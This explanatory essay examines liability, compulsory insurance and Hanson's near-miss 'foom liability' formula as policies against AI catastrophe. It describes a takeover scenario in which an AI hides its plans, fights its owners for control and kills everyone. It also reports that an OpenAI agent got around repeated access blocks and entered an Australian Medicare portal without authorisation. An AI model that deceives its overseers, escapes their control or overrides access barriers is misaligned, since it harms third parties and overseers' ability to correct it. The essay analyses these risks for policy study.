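# Foom liability and other market instruments for AI catastrophe

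## Liability, insurance and markets as alternatives to pauses and licences

Liability, compulsory insurance and markets in risk put a price on dangerous conduct instead of forbidding it. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), they would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, require them to show in advance that they could pay, and let insurers and investors quantify the danger. Their supporters mostly propose them as alternatives to two better-known proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe: a pause, which would temporarily stop companies from training more capable models, and a licence, which a company would need from a regulator before training or releasing a model.

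Some of these proposals come from economists who doubt that AI will soon destroy humanity but want a policy in case it does. The central figure is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has worked since 1988 on prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay if an event happens, so that the price serves as a probability estimate. Other proposals come from people who take catastrophe seriously, such as Cristian Trout, who studies insurance for AI, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants to change American liability law. Weil explained in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, that human extinction is among the outcomes that worry him. Both groups face the problem that a large enough disaster may leave no company to pay damages and no court to order the payment.

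### Harm to people outside the bargain

Suppose a customer uses a product bought from OpenAI and it injures a third person. The price the buyer and seller agreed on did not account for the risk to that person. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it is the core policy problem of advanced AI, since other people bear the risks that developers create, including risks as severe as helping terrorists build a bioweapon.

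On AXRP, Weil gives the example of a developer with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected gain is $50 billion. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh regulations. At that figure, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of those deaths is an expected loss of $80 billion, without counting future generations. The world should refuse the gamble, but the developer may well accept because its own losses would be limited to the company and the lives of the people in it.

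### Rules before the fact, payment after it

Governments can act before harm occurs, through licences, pauses, approvals or taxes, or make the injurer pay afterwards. Which works better depends largely on what can be measured. Weil, a former carbon tax campaigner, argues that a tax suits carbon dioxide because every tonne does about the same damage and governments can count tonnes, while no flood victim can trace the flood to one driver's exhaust. He expects the reverse with AI. A particular system will injure particular people, who will know whom to sue, but nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is at release. A tax on model size would charge careful and careless developers alike.

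Weil's larger argument is that a regulator can't write a good safety rule without knowing what makes an AI system safe, and nobody knows that yet, least of all Congress. Liability leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to work it out. A jury also decides later than a regulator, after a specific system has failed in a specific way.

Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw lawsuits mainly as a stopgap until proper regulation arrived, partly because they thought the courts could not deal adequately with very large harms. That is a real difficulty, and waiting for better information is little comfort if it takes a catastrophe to provide it. But licensing and liability insurance can be combined. On AXRP, Weil suggested a licence in which the regulator would set the amount of insurance a developer must hold, rather than approve or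 refuse a model's release. The developer could then release the model if it found an insurer willing to cover it at a price it could afford.

### Negligence, strict liability, damages and insurance

The relevant law is tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Most car accidents fall under negligence, which makes injurers pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. A driver who kept to the speed limit and watched the road may owe nothing to the person he hit. Dynamite and pet tigers fall under strict liability, which makes injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Courts reserve strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes these as uncommon activities that can put others at great risk even when done carefully.

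In *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives a practical reason for the difference. People know what careful driving looks like, but they know much less about how carefully to keep a tiger, and judges and juries are no better placed to say what proper care would be in building an AI that improves itself. Under strict liability, they don't have to decide. Strict liability also gives developers more financial reason to do safety research. Under negligence, a company that follows accepted practice owes nothing, so it has little financial reason to look for anything better, whereas under strict liability it saves money with every accident it prevents, including those that no accepted practice would have caught.

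Courts normally award compensatory damages, which equal the victims' loss. Punitive damages are added on top to punish or deter. If an injurer escapes payment three times out of four, compensatory damages alone make it pay for only a quarter of the harm it does, which weakens deterrence. Total awards of four times the loss would make it pay for all the harm on average. Hanson wants punitive damages because much AI harm might otherwise go unpunished. But American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far these can exceed compensatory damages.

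All of this assumes that the injurer can pay. A company that cannot pay the damages a court could award is "judgment-proof", and the damages beyond its means do not deter it. The usual remedy is compulsory liability insurance, in which the company pays a premium beforehand and the insurer pays the damages. Governments make drivers buy insurance, for example, because few could pay for a five-car pile-up out of their savings.

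Insurers can also do some of a regulator's work, a possibility Michael Klein of EconoFact (2026) raised in an interview about managing AI risks. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers and to charge reckless ones more. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, objected to Weil that the threat of damages will do little to deter a developer who sincerely believes its system is harmless. Weil's answer relies on insurance: the insurer need not share that belief, and the developer has to persuade it before release.

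Insurance can create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the cost of an accident. Insurers try to limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, excluding some conduct from cover and raising premiums after claims. The size of the possible loss is a harder problem. Weil understands that the largest policies now on sale stop at around $10 billion, which would cover about a thousand deaths at $10 million each. A risk is uninsurable if the possible loss is so large or so hard to estimate that no private insurer would cover it. Researchers who consider loss of control over AI uninsurable in this sense propose special instruments for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a research report on insurance for AI, lists government backstops, catastrophe bonds and a mutual insurer through which the developers of the most capable models would cover one another.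 Catastrophe bonds pay high interest, but their buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

### The foom scenario

"Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which one AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and becomes powerful enough to cause extreme harm. In Hanson's version on Overcoming Bias, the owners give a system the task of improving itself. It finds a secret, very large innovation that is useful across a wide range of tasks and keeps producing rapid gains over many orders of magnitude of ability. Along the way, the system becomes an agent that acts on its own values across many areas of life, and those values change radically. The owners either don't notice anything alarming or don't act on it before the system can hide its plans or take control of itself from them. The system keeps growing, then acts on its changed values and kills everyone.

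Hanson is less worried than many about an early catastrophe of this kind, apparently because every step on a long list has to happen. He also calls the innovation at the start unusually "lumpy", meaning that a single discovery has to bring an enormous gain, whereas progress more often comes in smaller pieces. The steps are not independent, though, so one cannot simply multiply their individual probabilities. For example, a system with very broad abilities would also be better at hiding its plans.

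Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific forecast about AI is unlikely, including extinction. He suspects that long argument about the subject breeds pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than a future whose parts fit together. But an unlikely event can still be worth paying to avoid, as in Weil's gamble, where one chance in a million was enough to make the bet a bad one.

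### A policy for people who disagree about the odds

Hanson does not want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. He favors what he calls robust policies, which bring large benefits if the risk of foom is high and do little harm if it is low. A pause does badly by that standard because it delays the benefits of the next models, and that loss is as large if foom was never going to happen as if it was close. Liability, by contrast, imposes damages only when something goes wrong.

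Foom liability aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe by making owners pay extra for near misses, which are events that cause limited harm but resemble a catastrophe and could have become one. For example, a system might try to hide its plans and fail, or might break free but have abilities too narrow to do much damage. Hanson thinks it plausible that there are many such events for every complete foom. If owners owe more the closer the miss, their efforts to avoid near misses should also make the worst case less likely. His damages formula is one way to set the charge.

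A legislator who puts the chance of foom at one in ten and another who puts it at one in a hundred thousand would not agree on a pause, but both might vote for near-miss liability. The first might do so because she expects it to make developers more cautious, and the second because he expects developers will rarely have to pay. Weil argues that whoever writes safety rules must know how large the risks are and what to do about them, while a liability system needs only an estimate of their size. The Institute for Law & AI holds that deep disagreement about AI risk makes liability indispensable.

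Some of the disagreement returns when legislators decide how heavy the extra damages should be, which Hanson expects them to argue about. Compulsory insurance also costs money every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, and an insurer with no idea of the odds may charge a great deal or refuse cover. One LessWrong writer, whose post is also titled *Foom Liability*, at first took Hanson's plan for a near-total ban on advanced AI. He or she later supported it as a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban, with compulsory cover of about $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious laboratories. Whether the policy is cheap when the risk is low depends on how much cover it requires.

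### What Cochrane and Cowen have backed

Other economists who are relaxed about AI have not all sided with Hanson. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. Cowen signed it, as did sixteen Nobel laureates. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution responded on X with "You must be kidding", quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

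Cochrane set out his objections on the Cato Institute's *AI*, a podcast episode about the statement. He said that anyone who wants to regulate should document a market failure, show that the regulation would fix it, and consider how regulators themselves fail. He rejected the idea of a regulator that approves AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, predicting that officials would use it to censor what chatbots tell people. He also suspected that established companies welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. Aeroplanes were dangerous at first too, he argued, and people fixed the problems as they found them. His essay "Just Relax", reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, similarly concludes in favour of competition, the rule of law, and institutions that remedy problems as they occur.

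Liability and insurance did not come up in the interview. Weil's externality is one candidate for the market failure that Cochrane asks for, and he seems likely to prefer lawsuits after an injury to permits before it. The aeroplane comparison is weaker for foom, because a plane crash leaves investigators and an industry that can learn from it, and foom might not.

Cowen's position has shifted more. His Bloomberg column *Who should be held liable for AI's harms?* (2023) opposed broad liability for developers. Drawing on the Coase theorem, he argued that the law should put liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. A zoo that leaves its lion's cage unlocked should therefore be liable, but an email provider should not be liable for a bank robbery planned by email. He thought that full liability for everything a language model produces would probably bankrupt its maker, but he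 allowed for partial liability where a simple fix exists. His examples were libel, costly bad advice and instructions for a cyberattack, which mostly involve a person who acts on what the model wrote. Because foom involves no such person, a developer whose system breaks out of its own computers looks a lot like the zoo. Cowen's principle would then seem to favour liability, provided that there is an affordable way to contain the system.

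Cowen has since accepted some rules that apply before harm occurs and opposed others. In March 2026 he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* that informal supervision by the national security establishment, backed by the threat of formal regulation, had worked relatively well but could not last. The next month, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Got personal financial, medical data you'd like to keep private?*, he told a Harvard audience that governments should register AI agents (systems that act on their own) and be able to turn them off, and that agents would ideally hold minimum capital, as banks do. After the federal government restricted Anthropic's AI model Fable 5 in June, he warned in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that such a move could cripple progress. He disclosed there that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

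Cowen worked out the capital idea in August 2026 with Sonia Farrell Pearson of Harvard. Their paper, *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, considers agents that nobody can trace to a legally accountable person or institution, perhaps because the owner has died or is a shell company with no money. They think having something to lose could make such an agent behave only if it keeps a stable identity over time, values money, and holds that money where a court can seize it. Insurance could replace capital, though an agent able to shed its identity could also shed its accident record. They present this as an exploratory test, not a recommendation.

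They expect the threat of a fine to work best on agents that already mostly comply, much as speeding tickets work on ordinary drivers, and think it unlikely to improve a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with those of the people around it. The system in the foom scenario is misaligned by definition, so a financial deterrent against foom has to work on the people and companies that build the system, before they lose control of it.

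## Why damages fail to deter a firm that cannot pay them

The economic case for liability starts with a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes. Such a firm will compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it would prevent, as society would want it to. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the field, models this choice with a firm that spends *x* on care. An accident does harm *h* and happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, so the expected total cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability the firm pays for its own care and for the harm from every accident, so its expected cost is the same as society's. It will keep spending on care until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

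Negligence can produce the same level of care. If courts set the standard at the ideal level, a firm that meets it owes nothing and a firm that falls short owes damages for the full harm, so meeting the standard is cheaper. But the court then has to judge the firm's care, and some precautions are almost impossible to check. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. Negligence also lets firms engage in a dangerous activity too much, because a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents it still causes. A developer that trained ten risky models, each with reasonable care, would owe no more than one that trained a single model with the same care.

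### When the harm exceeds the firm's wealth

All of this assumes that the firm can pay *h*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) examines what happens when it can't. Someone with $30,000 who faces a judgment of $100,000 loses only $30,000, and so treats the accident as if it had done $30,000 of harm. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that plans a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The company might build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

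Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, is worth $100 billion and each year has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. It could halve that chance by spending $3 billion a year. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion a year to $5 billion, so society would gain $5 billion from a $3 billion precaution. But the firm can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so its own expected loss would fall only from $1 billion a year to $0.5 billion. It would therefore not spend the $3 billion, even under strict liability and even if the courts never made a mistake.

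Greater potential harm does not give the firm more reason to take the precaution. If the harm were $10 trillion, the precaution would be worth $50 billion a year to society but still only $0.5 billion to the firm. The firm would also stay in the business when it ought to leave, because profits of $2 billion a year would cover its expected loss of $1 billion but fall far short of the $10 billion of expected harm.

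The firm could be worth less than the full trillion and still take the precaution, though. Under strict liability, it would do so once it was worth $600 billion, because halving a 1 per cent chance of losing that much saves an expected $3 billion. Under negligence, $300 billion would be enough if courts treated the precaution as part of reasonable care, because taking it would then free the firm from its whole expected loss instead of half of it.

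Shavell proved a general version of this. Under strict liability, the poorest injurers take no care, and care then rises gradually with wealth. Under negligence, injurers jump to the right level of care while they are still too poor to pay for the harm. Inability to pay therefore weakens strict liability, the rule Hanson prefers, more than it weakens negligence. Negligence's advantage is little help with AI if courts can't say what reasonable care would be, as Hanson argues. The ranking is also disputed. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds more care under strict liability when precautions cost money, although negligence still does better in the invented example, where the firm must buy the whole precaution or none.

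A firm in this position has little reason to insure voluntarily. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $10 billion a year, and $9 billion of that would cover harm the firm would never have paid for without insurance. Compulsory insurance would make it pay the full $10 billion, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that such requirements tend to make firms less careful when insurers cannot observe what their customers do.

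In 1986 Shavell went through several other remedies and found a weakness in each:

- Governments could require a minimum level of assets. But that would shut out firms able to pay for the expected harm merely because they could not pay for the worst case. A developer able to pay $10 billion a year would still fail a $1 trillion asset test.
- Courts could make a parent company or other related party liable too. This helps only if that party has money of its own and can control what the injurer does.
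- Criminal law could threaten people with prison, which they may fear even when they have no more money to lose. Imprisonment is costly for society.
- A regulator could order the precaution directly. It would have to know which precaution to order, and a firm that complied would still not pay for the remaining risk, so it might do too much of the activity.

### Firms that escape payment, and the damages multiplier

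A firm that can pay damages may also avoid them because nobody sues it or nobody can prove that it caused the harm. Economists used to treat this as the same problem as bankruptcy. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating the "disappearing defendant", who escapes liability, from the judgment-proof one, who can't pay. The distinction matters for AI because the standard remedy for defendants who escape liability doesn't help when a defendant can't pay.

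That remedy is to multiply damages by one over the chance of being held liable, as in the fourfold award for an injurer who pays one time in four. If that chance is *q*, total damages are *h*/*q* and the firm pays *h* on average. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, concluded that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They allowed that courts might also need punitive damages to take away the gains from malicious acts. By this reasoning, a company that is certain to be caught should usually pay only compensatory damages. American law gives weight to how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, which they saw as in tension with deterrence. They also doubted that punitive damages against a corporation punish the right people, since shareholders and customers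 often pay instead of the employees at fault.

AI developers could escape liability in several ways. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that negligence may be hard to prove when an AI agent acts on its own, because the developer can say that nobody could have foreseen what it did. A developer might also blame a user who "jailbroke" the model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards), though it would have to identify the user and prove the jailbreak. Strict liability would remove much of the argument about foresight, but victims would still have to show whose system hurt them, and the developer may hold the evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts should not treat missing evidence as neutral when the developer or the company deploying the system controlled the logs.

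So there is a respectable argument for multiplying damages in AI cases, but multiplied damages exhaust the firm's money sooner. Suppose the $100 billion developer has a one-in-four chance of being held liable. With compensatory damages alone, it could pay any judgment for harm of up to $100 billion. With damages multiplied by four, it runs out of money at $25 billion of harm. In the $1 trillion disaster, compensatory damages would already take everything the firm has, so raising them to the $4 trillion the formula calls for adds nothing. On average the firm would pay $25 billion, a fortieth of the harm.

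The multiplier can also remove the firm's reason to stop an accident from getting worse. Suppose an accident grows from $30 billion of harm to $80 billion. Under compensatory damages, the firm would owe another $50 billion if a court held it liable. Under fourfold damages, the first $30 billion of harm would already bankrupt the firm, so the next $50 billion would cost it nothing more.

In a complete foom, the formula fails altogether. If no court survives, the chance of being held liable is zero, and the formula requires dividing by that chance. Hanson and Weil would instead add the extra damages to near misses, when a court still exists and the firm still has money to lose.

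### Shavell's test for regulation, applied to frontier AI

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published 1984) identifies four considerations for deciding whether governments should rely on liability or regulate before harm occurs: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Regulation has the advantage when the government is well informed and injurers probably could not pay or would not be sued. Shavell thought that many serious hazards to health and the environment call for substantial regulation on these grounds.

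Weil prefers liability mainly because developers know more about their own models than any regulator does. But developers may not know much more than anyone else about how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and they have a commercial reason to be optimistic. Their knowledge still favours liability for frontier AI, though less clearly than it would for a factory owner who has seen twenty years of injuries from the same machine.

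Whether a developer can pay damages depends on the size of the accident. A large developer can pay for libel, ruinous financial advice or even a serious cyberattack, but not for the trillion-dollar disaster in the example, let alone human extinction. The case for regulation is about as strong as it could be for disasters on that scale.

The chance of a lawsuit also depends on the type of harm. Weil is probably right that someone injured by a particular system will often know whom to sue. But it would be hard to sue over a more polarised electorate, or to trace a loss of trust in the news to one company's model. If courts still functioned after a catastrophe, an enormous investigation might well identify the company responsible, but the bigger problem would be that the company couldn't pay.

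Running costs matter least of the four factors for catastrophic risk, because those of either liability or regulation would be small compared with a trillion dollars in harm. Liability has an advantage where accidents are rare, because much of its cost arises only after someone has been hurt. But so few companies train frontier models that a regulator could inspect all of them without a large staff.

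These considerations favour liability for ordinary AI accidents and regulation for catastrophes, but only if the regulator can find a rule that works. In the invented example, the firm knows about the $3 billion precaution but won't pay for it, and a regulator who would order it may never have heard of it.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) recommends using both liability and regulation. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while liability is too weak because some injurers can't pay and others are never sued. Neither is always better, and the combination generally does better than either alone. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2011) reaches a similar conclusion about taxes on risky activities. It recommends keeping liability in full, because liability doesn't require the government to estimate expected harm, and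 adding a tax only to make up for the lawsuits that nobody brings.

### Approval, testing and liability in a formal model

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have compared the main options in a model built for AI, and their answer has changed. Their 2023 paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, models one developer and many identical households over two periods. The developer chooses how novel to make its algorithm. Greater novelty makes the product more valuable but its harm to society more uncertain. In the first period the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or test it on a small group, and either choice fully reveals the harm. In the second period it decides whether to sell the product or withdraw it. Without regulation, the developer releases too readily because it considers only the harm it suffers itself, which is the same as the harm to one household.

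When release required approval, developers would still design algorithms that were too risky. Unlimited liability solved this problem by making the developer pay for everyone's losses. The developer then chose the right level of novelty, tested when it should and withdrew harmful products.

Guerreiro and colleagues then capped the developer's payments at its revenue in each period. The cap caused no problem in the second period, because by then the developer knew how harmful the product was, and selling a very harmful one would lose it all its revenue and still leave it to suffer its own share of the harm. In the first period, though, the developer released too early because it could ignore the part of a possible disaster that it would never have to pay for. Adding mandatory testing to capped liability corrected this and gave the best possible outcome whenever testing was worth doing, without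 requiring the developer to get permission to release.

The latest version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) favours approval over liability. Its important new assumption is that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and do not give up that optimism merely because others disagree. Liability still works when everyone holds the same beliefs, but a more optimistic developer expects to pay less than the true expected harm, so it releases products that society would hold back.

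If the firm in the invented example had unlimited wealth but believed that the chance of disaster was 0.1 per cent a year when it was really 1 per cent, it would expect to save only $0.5 billion by halving the chance. The judgment-proof firm would have saved the same amount, so the wealthy firm would also refuse to spend the $3 billion. Filan's objection about sincere developers therefore holds however much money the firm has.

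If the regulator instead set a tax based on its own estimate of the harm, it would have to adjust the tax for each developer's optimism to get the incentives right. But it can't observe that optimism, and developers would pretend to be pessimists because pessimists would pay less.

The policy that works in the 2026 model has two stages. The regulator first either allows immediate release or limits the product to a test group, then uses the test results to approve or withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues restore the cap on liability and assume everyone shares the same beliefs. Testing with approval still works, but capped liability now fails in both periods, probably because testing in this version leaves some of the danger undiscovered, so a product could pass its test and still do more harm than the developer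 could pay for.

The reversal owes much to what the economists left out. In the 2026 model, the developer already has a finished algorithm, so their earlier objection that approval does not stop companies from designing excessively risky products does not apply. They also measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs and allow developers to be too optimistic but never too pessimistic. If the regulator's fears were exaggerated, it would keep useful products off the market, and this would not count as a loss in the model. Cochrane, who expects regulators to abuse such powers, would be unlikely to accept these assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the danger, and courts can enforce damages.

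They also report that people once found it implausible that a company would restrict its own product to learn about the risks. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, in a limited release called Project Glasswing. Developers in their model also sometimes test voluntarily, but on more people than society would choose.

Other recent models relax different assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast their result with Joshua Gans's 2025 paper, where taxes set in advance do achieve the best outcome because developers have no private beliefs for the regulator to guess. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2025) favour trial releases whose size limits change as the regulator learns. Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua (2026) study how to design liability when the risk is catastrophic, and Chen Lian and Andreas Schaab (2026) add competition between countries, which changes each government's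 incentive to regulate.

Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company and takes catastrophe seriously, explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* why even a solvent developer might take too little care. He describes companies racing for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that no company wants to fund alone because its rivals would also benefit. A company may also expect the government to bail it out. In his framework, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates.

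Foom fits awkwardly into the two-stage policy. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm grows with the number of users, which makes a trial on a small group relatively safe. But a system that escaped from the laboratory while improving itself could do enormous harm before it had any users. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a release that nobody can reverse. In that case testing is useless, and the regulator should allow only the algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. The regulator would then have to estimate the odds, which Hanson wanted policy to avoid.

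## Hanson's foom liability

Under Hanson's proposal, a court would count the features that an accident shared with the foom scenario and raise the damages for each one.

### The formula

The rule would apply to certain harms caused through AI. Liability would be strict, and developers at substantial risk of having to pay would need insurance or other proof that they could. Hanson's formula for the damages, on Overcoming Bias, is

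*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

- *D* is the damages the developer owes.
- *H* is the harm the victims suffered, in money.
- *M* is a fixed sum above zero, which the court adds to the harm before multiplying.
- *F* is a multiplier greater than one.
- *N* is the number of conditions, out of a list of eight, that contributed to causing the harm.

The eight conditions are:

- the system was improving itself
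- it was agentic, meaning that it pursued goals through its own actions
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived someone intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners.

Most of the items on the list come from the foom story. The list leaves out the secret, enormous innovation that starts the story, although that innovation is a large part of why the story is unlikely.

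Suppose a system does $50 million of harm and the legislature has set *M* at $10 million and *F* at 2. If five conditions contributed, the court multiplies $60 million by 32 and the developer owes $1.92 billion. If all eight contributed, the multiplier is 256 and the developer owes $15.4 billion. If the legislature had set *F* at 4, the developer would owe about $3.9 trillion for the same accident with all eight conditions, nearly 79,000 times the harm.

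Each condition met multiplies the liability by *F*, so each adds more than the one before. With *F* at 2, the first condition adds $60 million and the eighth adds $7.7 billion. A developer whose system already meets seven conditions therefore has a very strong financial incentive to prevent the eighth.

*M* matters most when the harm is small, so a developer would still owe a lot for a near miss in which luck or quick action limited the damage. Suppose an accident meets five conditions but does only $10,000 of measurable damage. Without *M*, the developer would owe $320,000, which a large company would hardly notice. With *M* at $10 million, it would owe about $320 million. For a $10 billion accident, the same *M* would raise the liability by only 0.1%.

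A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked how *M* could be anything but zero, since a positive value seemed to mean that everyone owes damages at all times. Hanson's definition of a near miss deals with this. He would allow a claim whenever one party harms another in a way it had a duty to avoid, an AI mediates the harm, and at least one of the eight factors is present. Nobody owes *M* until an AI has harmed someone. But in an accident with five of these factors, liability would jump from zero to $320 million with the first dollar of harm.

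The award for the $10,000 accident would also strain the constitutional limit on punitive damages, because it would be about 32,000 times the victims' loss. Weil suggested on AXRP that a statute might address much of the Supreme Court's concern by giving companies fair notice of what they could owe.

### Why charge for near misses?

Charging for near misses does the most good if they far outnumber complete fooms, as Hanson expects. Whether they do depends on the chance of stopping a system along the way. Suppose a system has to get through eight stages to kill everyone, with an even chance of failing at each. On average, one attempt in 256 would succeed. Half of all attempts would fail at the first stage and look nothing like a catastrophe, but about seven in 256 would get through at least five stages before failing, giving courts several close misses to punish for every disaster.

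If the system instead has a 99 per cent chance of getting through each stage, about 92 attempts in 100 would end in catastrophe, with only one near miss for every twelve disasters. This is closer to what many people who fear foom expect. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias wrote that a sufficiently capable system would realise it was more likely to succeed if it waited. If its abilities were growing very fast, it might need to wait only briefly to turn an even chance of success into near certainty. The commenter did not find the foom camp's case compelling, but saw why that camp would expect little from penalties for near misses.

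Weil shares some of this worry, and told AXRP that governments will need other tools for any kinds of catastrophe that come without near misses. But he thinks the number of lawsuits matters less than it seems. If developers expect that a dangerous system will probably cause a punishable accident before a catastrophe, and are careful enough as a result, nobody has to sue. Even if one system would cause no near misses, similar systems might, and a developer can't be sure in advance which kind it is building.

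He also worries that developers might learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For example, a company that retrained its model after every lie it caught might end up with a model whose lies were harder to catch. There would then be fewer near misses and fewer lawsuits, which would look like success even though the danger was the same.

Even if near misses are common, the penalties may be too small. Extinction cost $80 quadrillion in Weil's gamble, while a developer would owe $15.4 billion for an accident that meets all eight conditions. Developers would bear the whole expected cost of extinction only if there were about five million such accidents for every extinction, or about 20,000 with *F* at 4. Hanson promises only "substantial efforts" to avoid the worst case, and McCluskey, the LessWrong writer who came to support his plan, guessed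 that liability would supply a tenth of the ideal incentive.

### Scoring the Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training and testing broke into an Australian government website. It was an experimental model for internal use, without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that the agent met repeated blocks, found a way around them and gained unauthorised access to the Medicare statistics portal, where it read non-public files and wrote files of its own.

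Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), because the data were aggregate statistics and the agent had seen nobody's medical records. But OpenAI took almost two months to find the breach and almost another month to report it. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

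No country has foom liability, so what follows is an exercise. Several of the eight conditions are fairly easy to decide:

- The system was plainly agentic. It kept trying new approaches without asking anyone.
- Nothing in the accounts from OpenAI or Albanese suggests that it deceived anyone. It got past a computer's defences, but that is different from lying to a person.
- Its values do not seem to have changed, since it was still looking for the spending figures after it broke in.
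- It did not fight its owners for control. The blocks it got around belonged to the Australian government, and OpenAI could presumably have switched it off at any time, had anyone been watching.

The other four are open to argument. OpenAI trains its models on research questions from many subjects, so a court would probably find that this model could do a wide range of tasks. The company could reply that this task was narrow and that the model's other abilities played no part in the harm. A victim might argue that a model in training is improving itself. That argument seems weak, because OpenAI was improving the model and the task had nothing to do with building better AI.

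It is harder to say whether the monitoring was negligent. The security researcher Ax Sharma thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government took to detect the breach (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). He warned that if one of the best-resourced laboratories can't see its own agent breaking into someone else's system, other organisations should assume that they can't either. His remark suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but it could also help OpenAI's defence by suggesting that poor monitoring may be normal, since courts often judge care partly by industry practice. OpenAI could add that it found the breach itself, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs (Information Age 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

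The condition "stealing non-owner property" may also be met. The agent copied files that belonged to the Australian government, but the government still had the originals. Hanson doesn't define whether stealing includes copying or only taking something away from its owner, and the condition is met only if copying counts.

With *M* at $10 million and the harm close to zero, the bill would be:

| Conditions the court accepts | *F* = 2 | *F* = 4 |
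|---|---|---|
| Agentic | $20 million | $40 million |
| Also a wide range of tasks | $40 million | $160 million |
| Also negligent monitoring | $80 million | $640 million |
| Also theft | $160 million | $2.56 billion |
| Also self-improvement | $320 million | $10.2 billion |

The order of the conditions makes no difference, because each one the court accepts multiplies the damages by *F*. How the court defines "stealing" could alone change the damages by $80 million if *F* is 2, or by $1.9 billion if *F* is 4.

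OpenAI might also owe nothing, because Hanson's definition requires that someone be hurt, and OpenAI's lawyers would say that reading some aggregate statistics hurt nobody. The government could answer that its staff had to investigate the breach and secure the portal. If a court accepted $1 million for that work, the four-condition bill with *F* at 2 would be $176 million. Only $16 million of that would come from the work, but without some accepted loss the government could not claim anything.

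The breach also shows how much AI has changed what the rule would cover. Hanson replied to a critic on Overcoming Bias that if near misses as he defined them were rare, the new lawsuits would also be rare and would affect the industry only modestly. But his definition requires only one of the eight factors, and nearly every general-purpose agent now meets two of them by being general-purpose and an agent. If such an agent made a mistake that cost a customer's neighbour $1,000, and both factors contributed, its developer would owe about $40 million with *F* at 2. A rule that expensive would fail Hanson's own test of a robust policy, which is that it should be cheap if foom was never going to happen.

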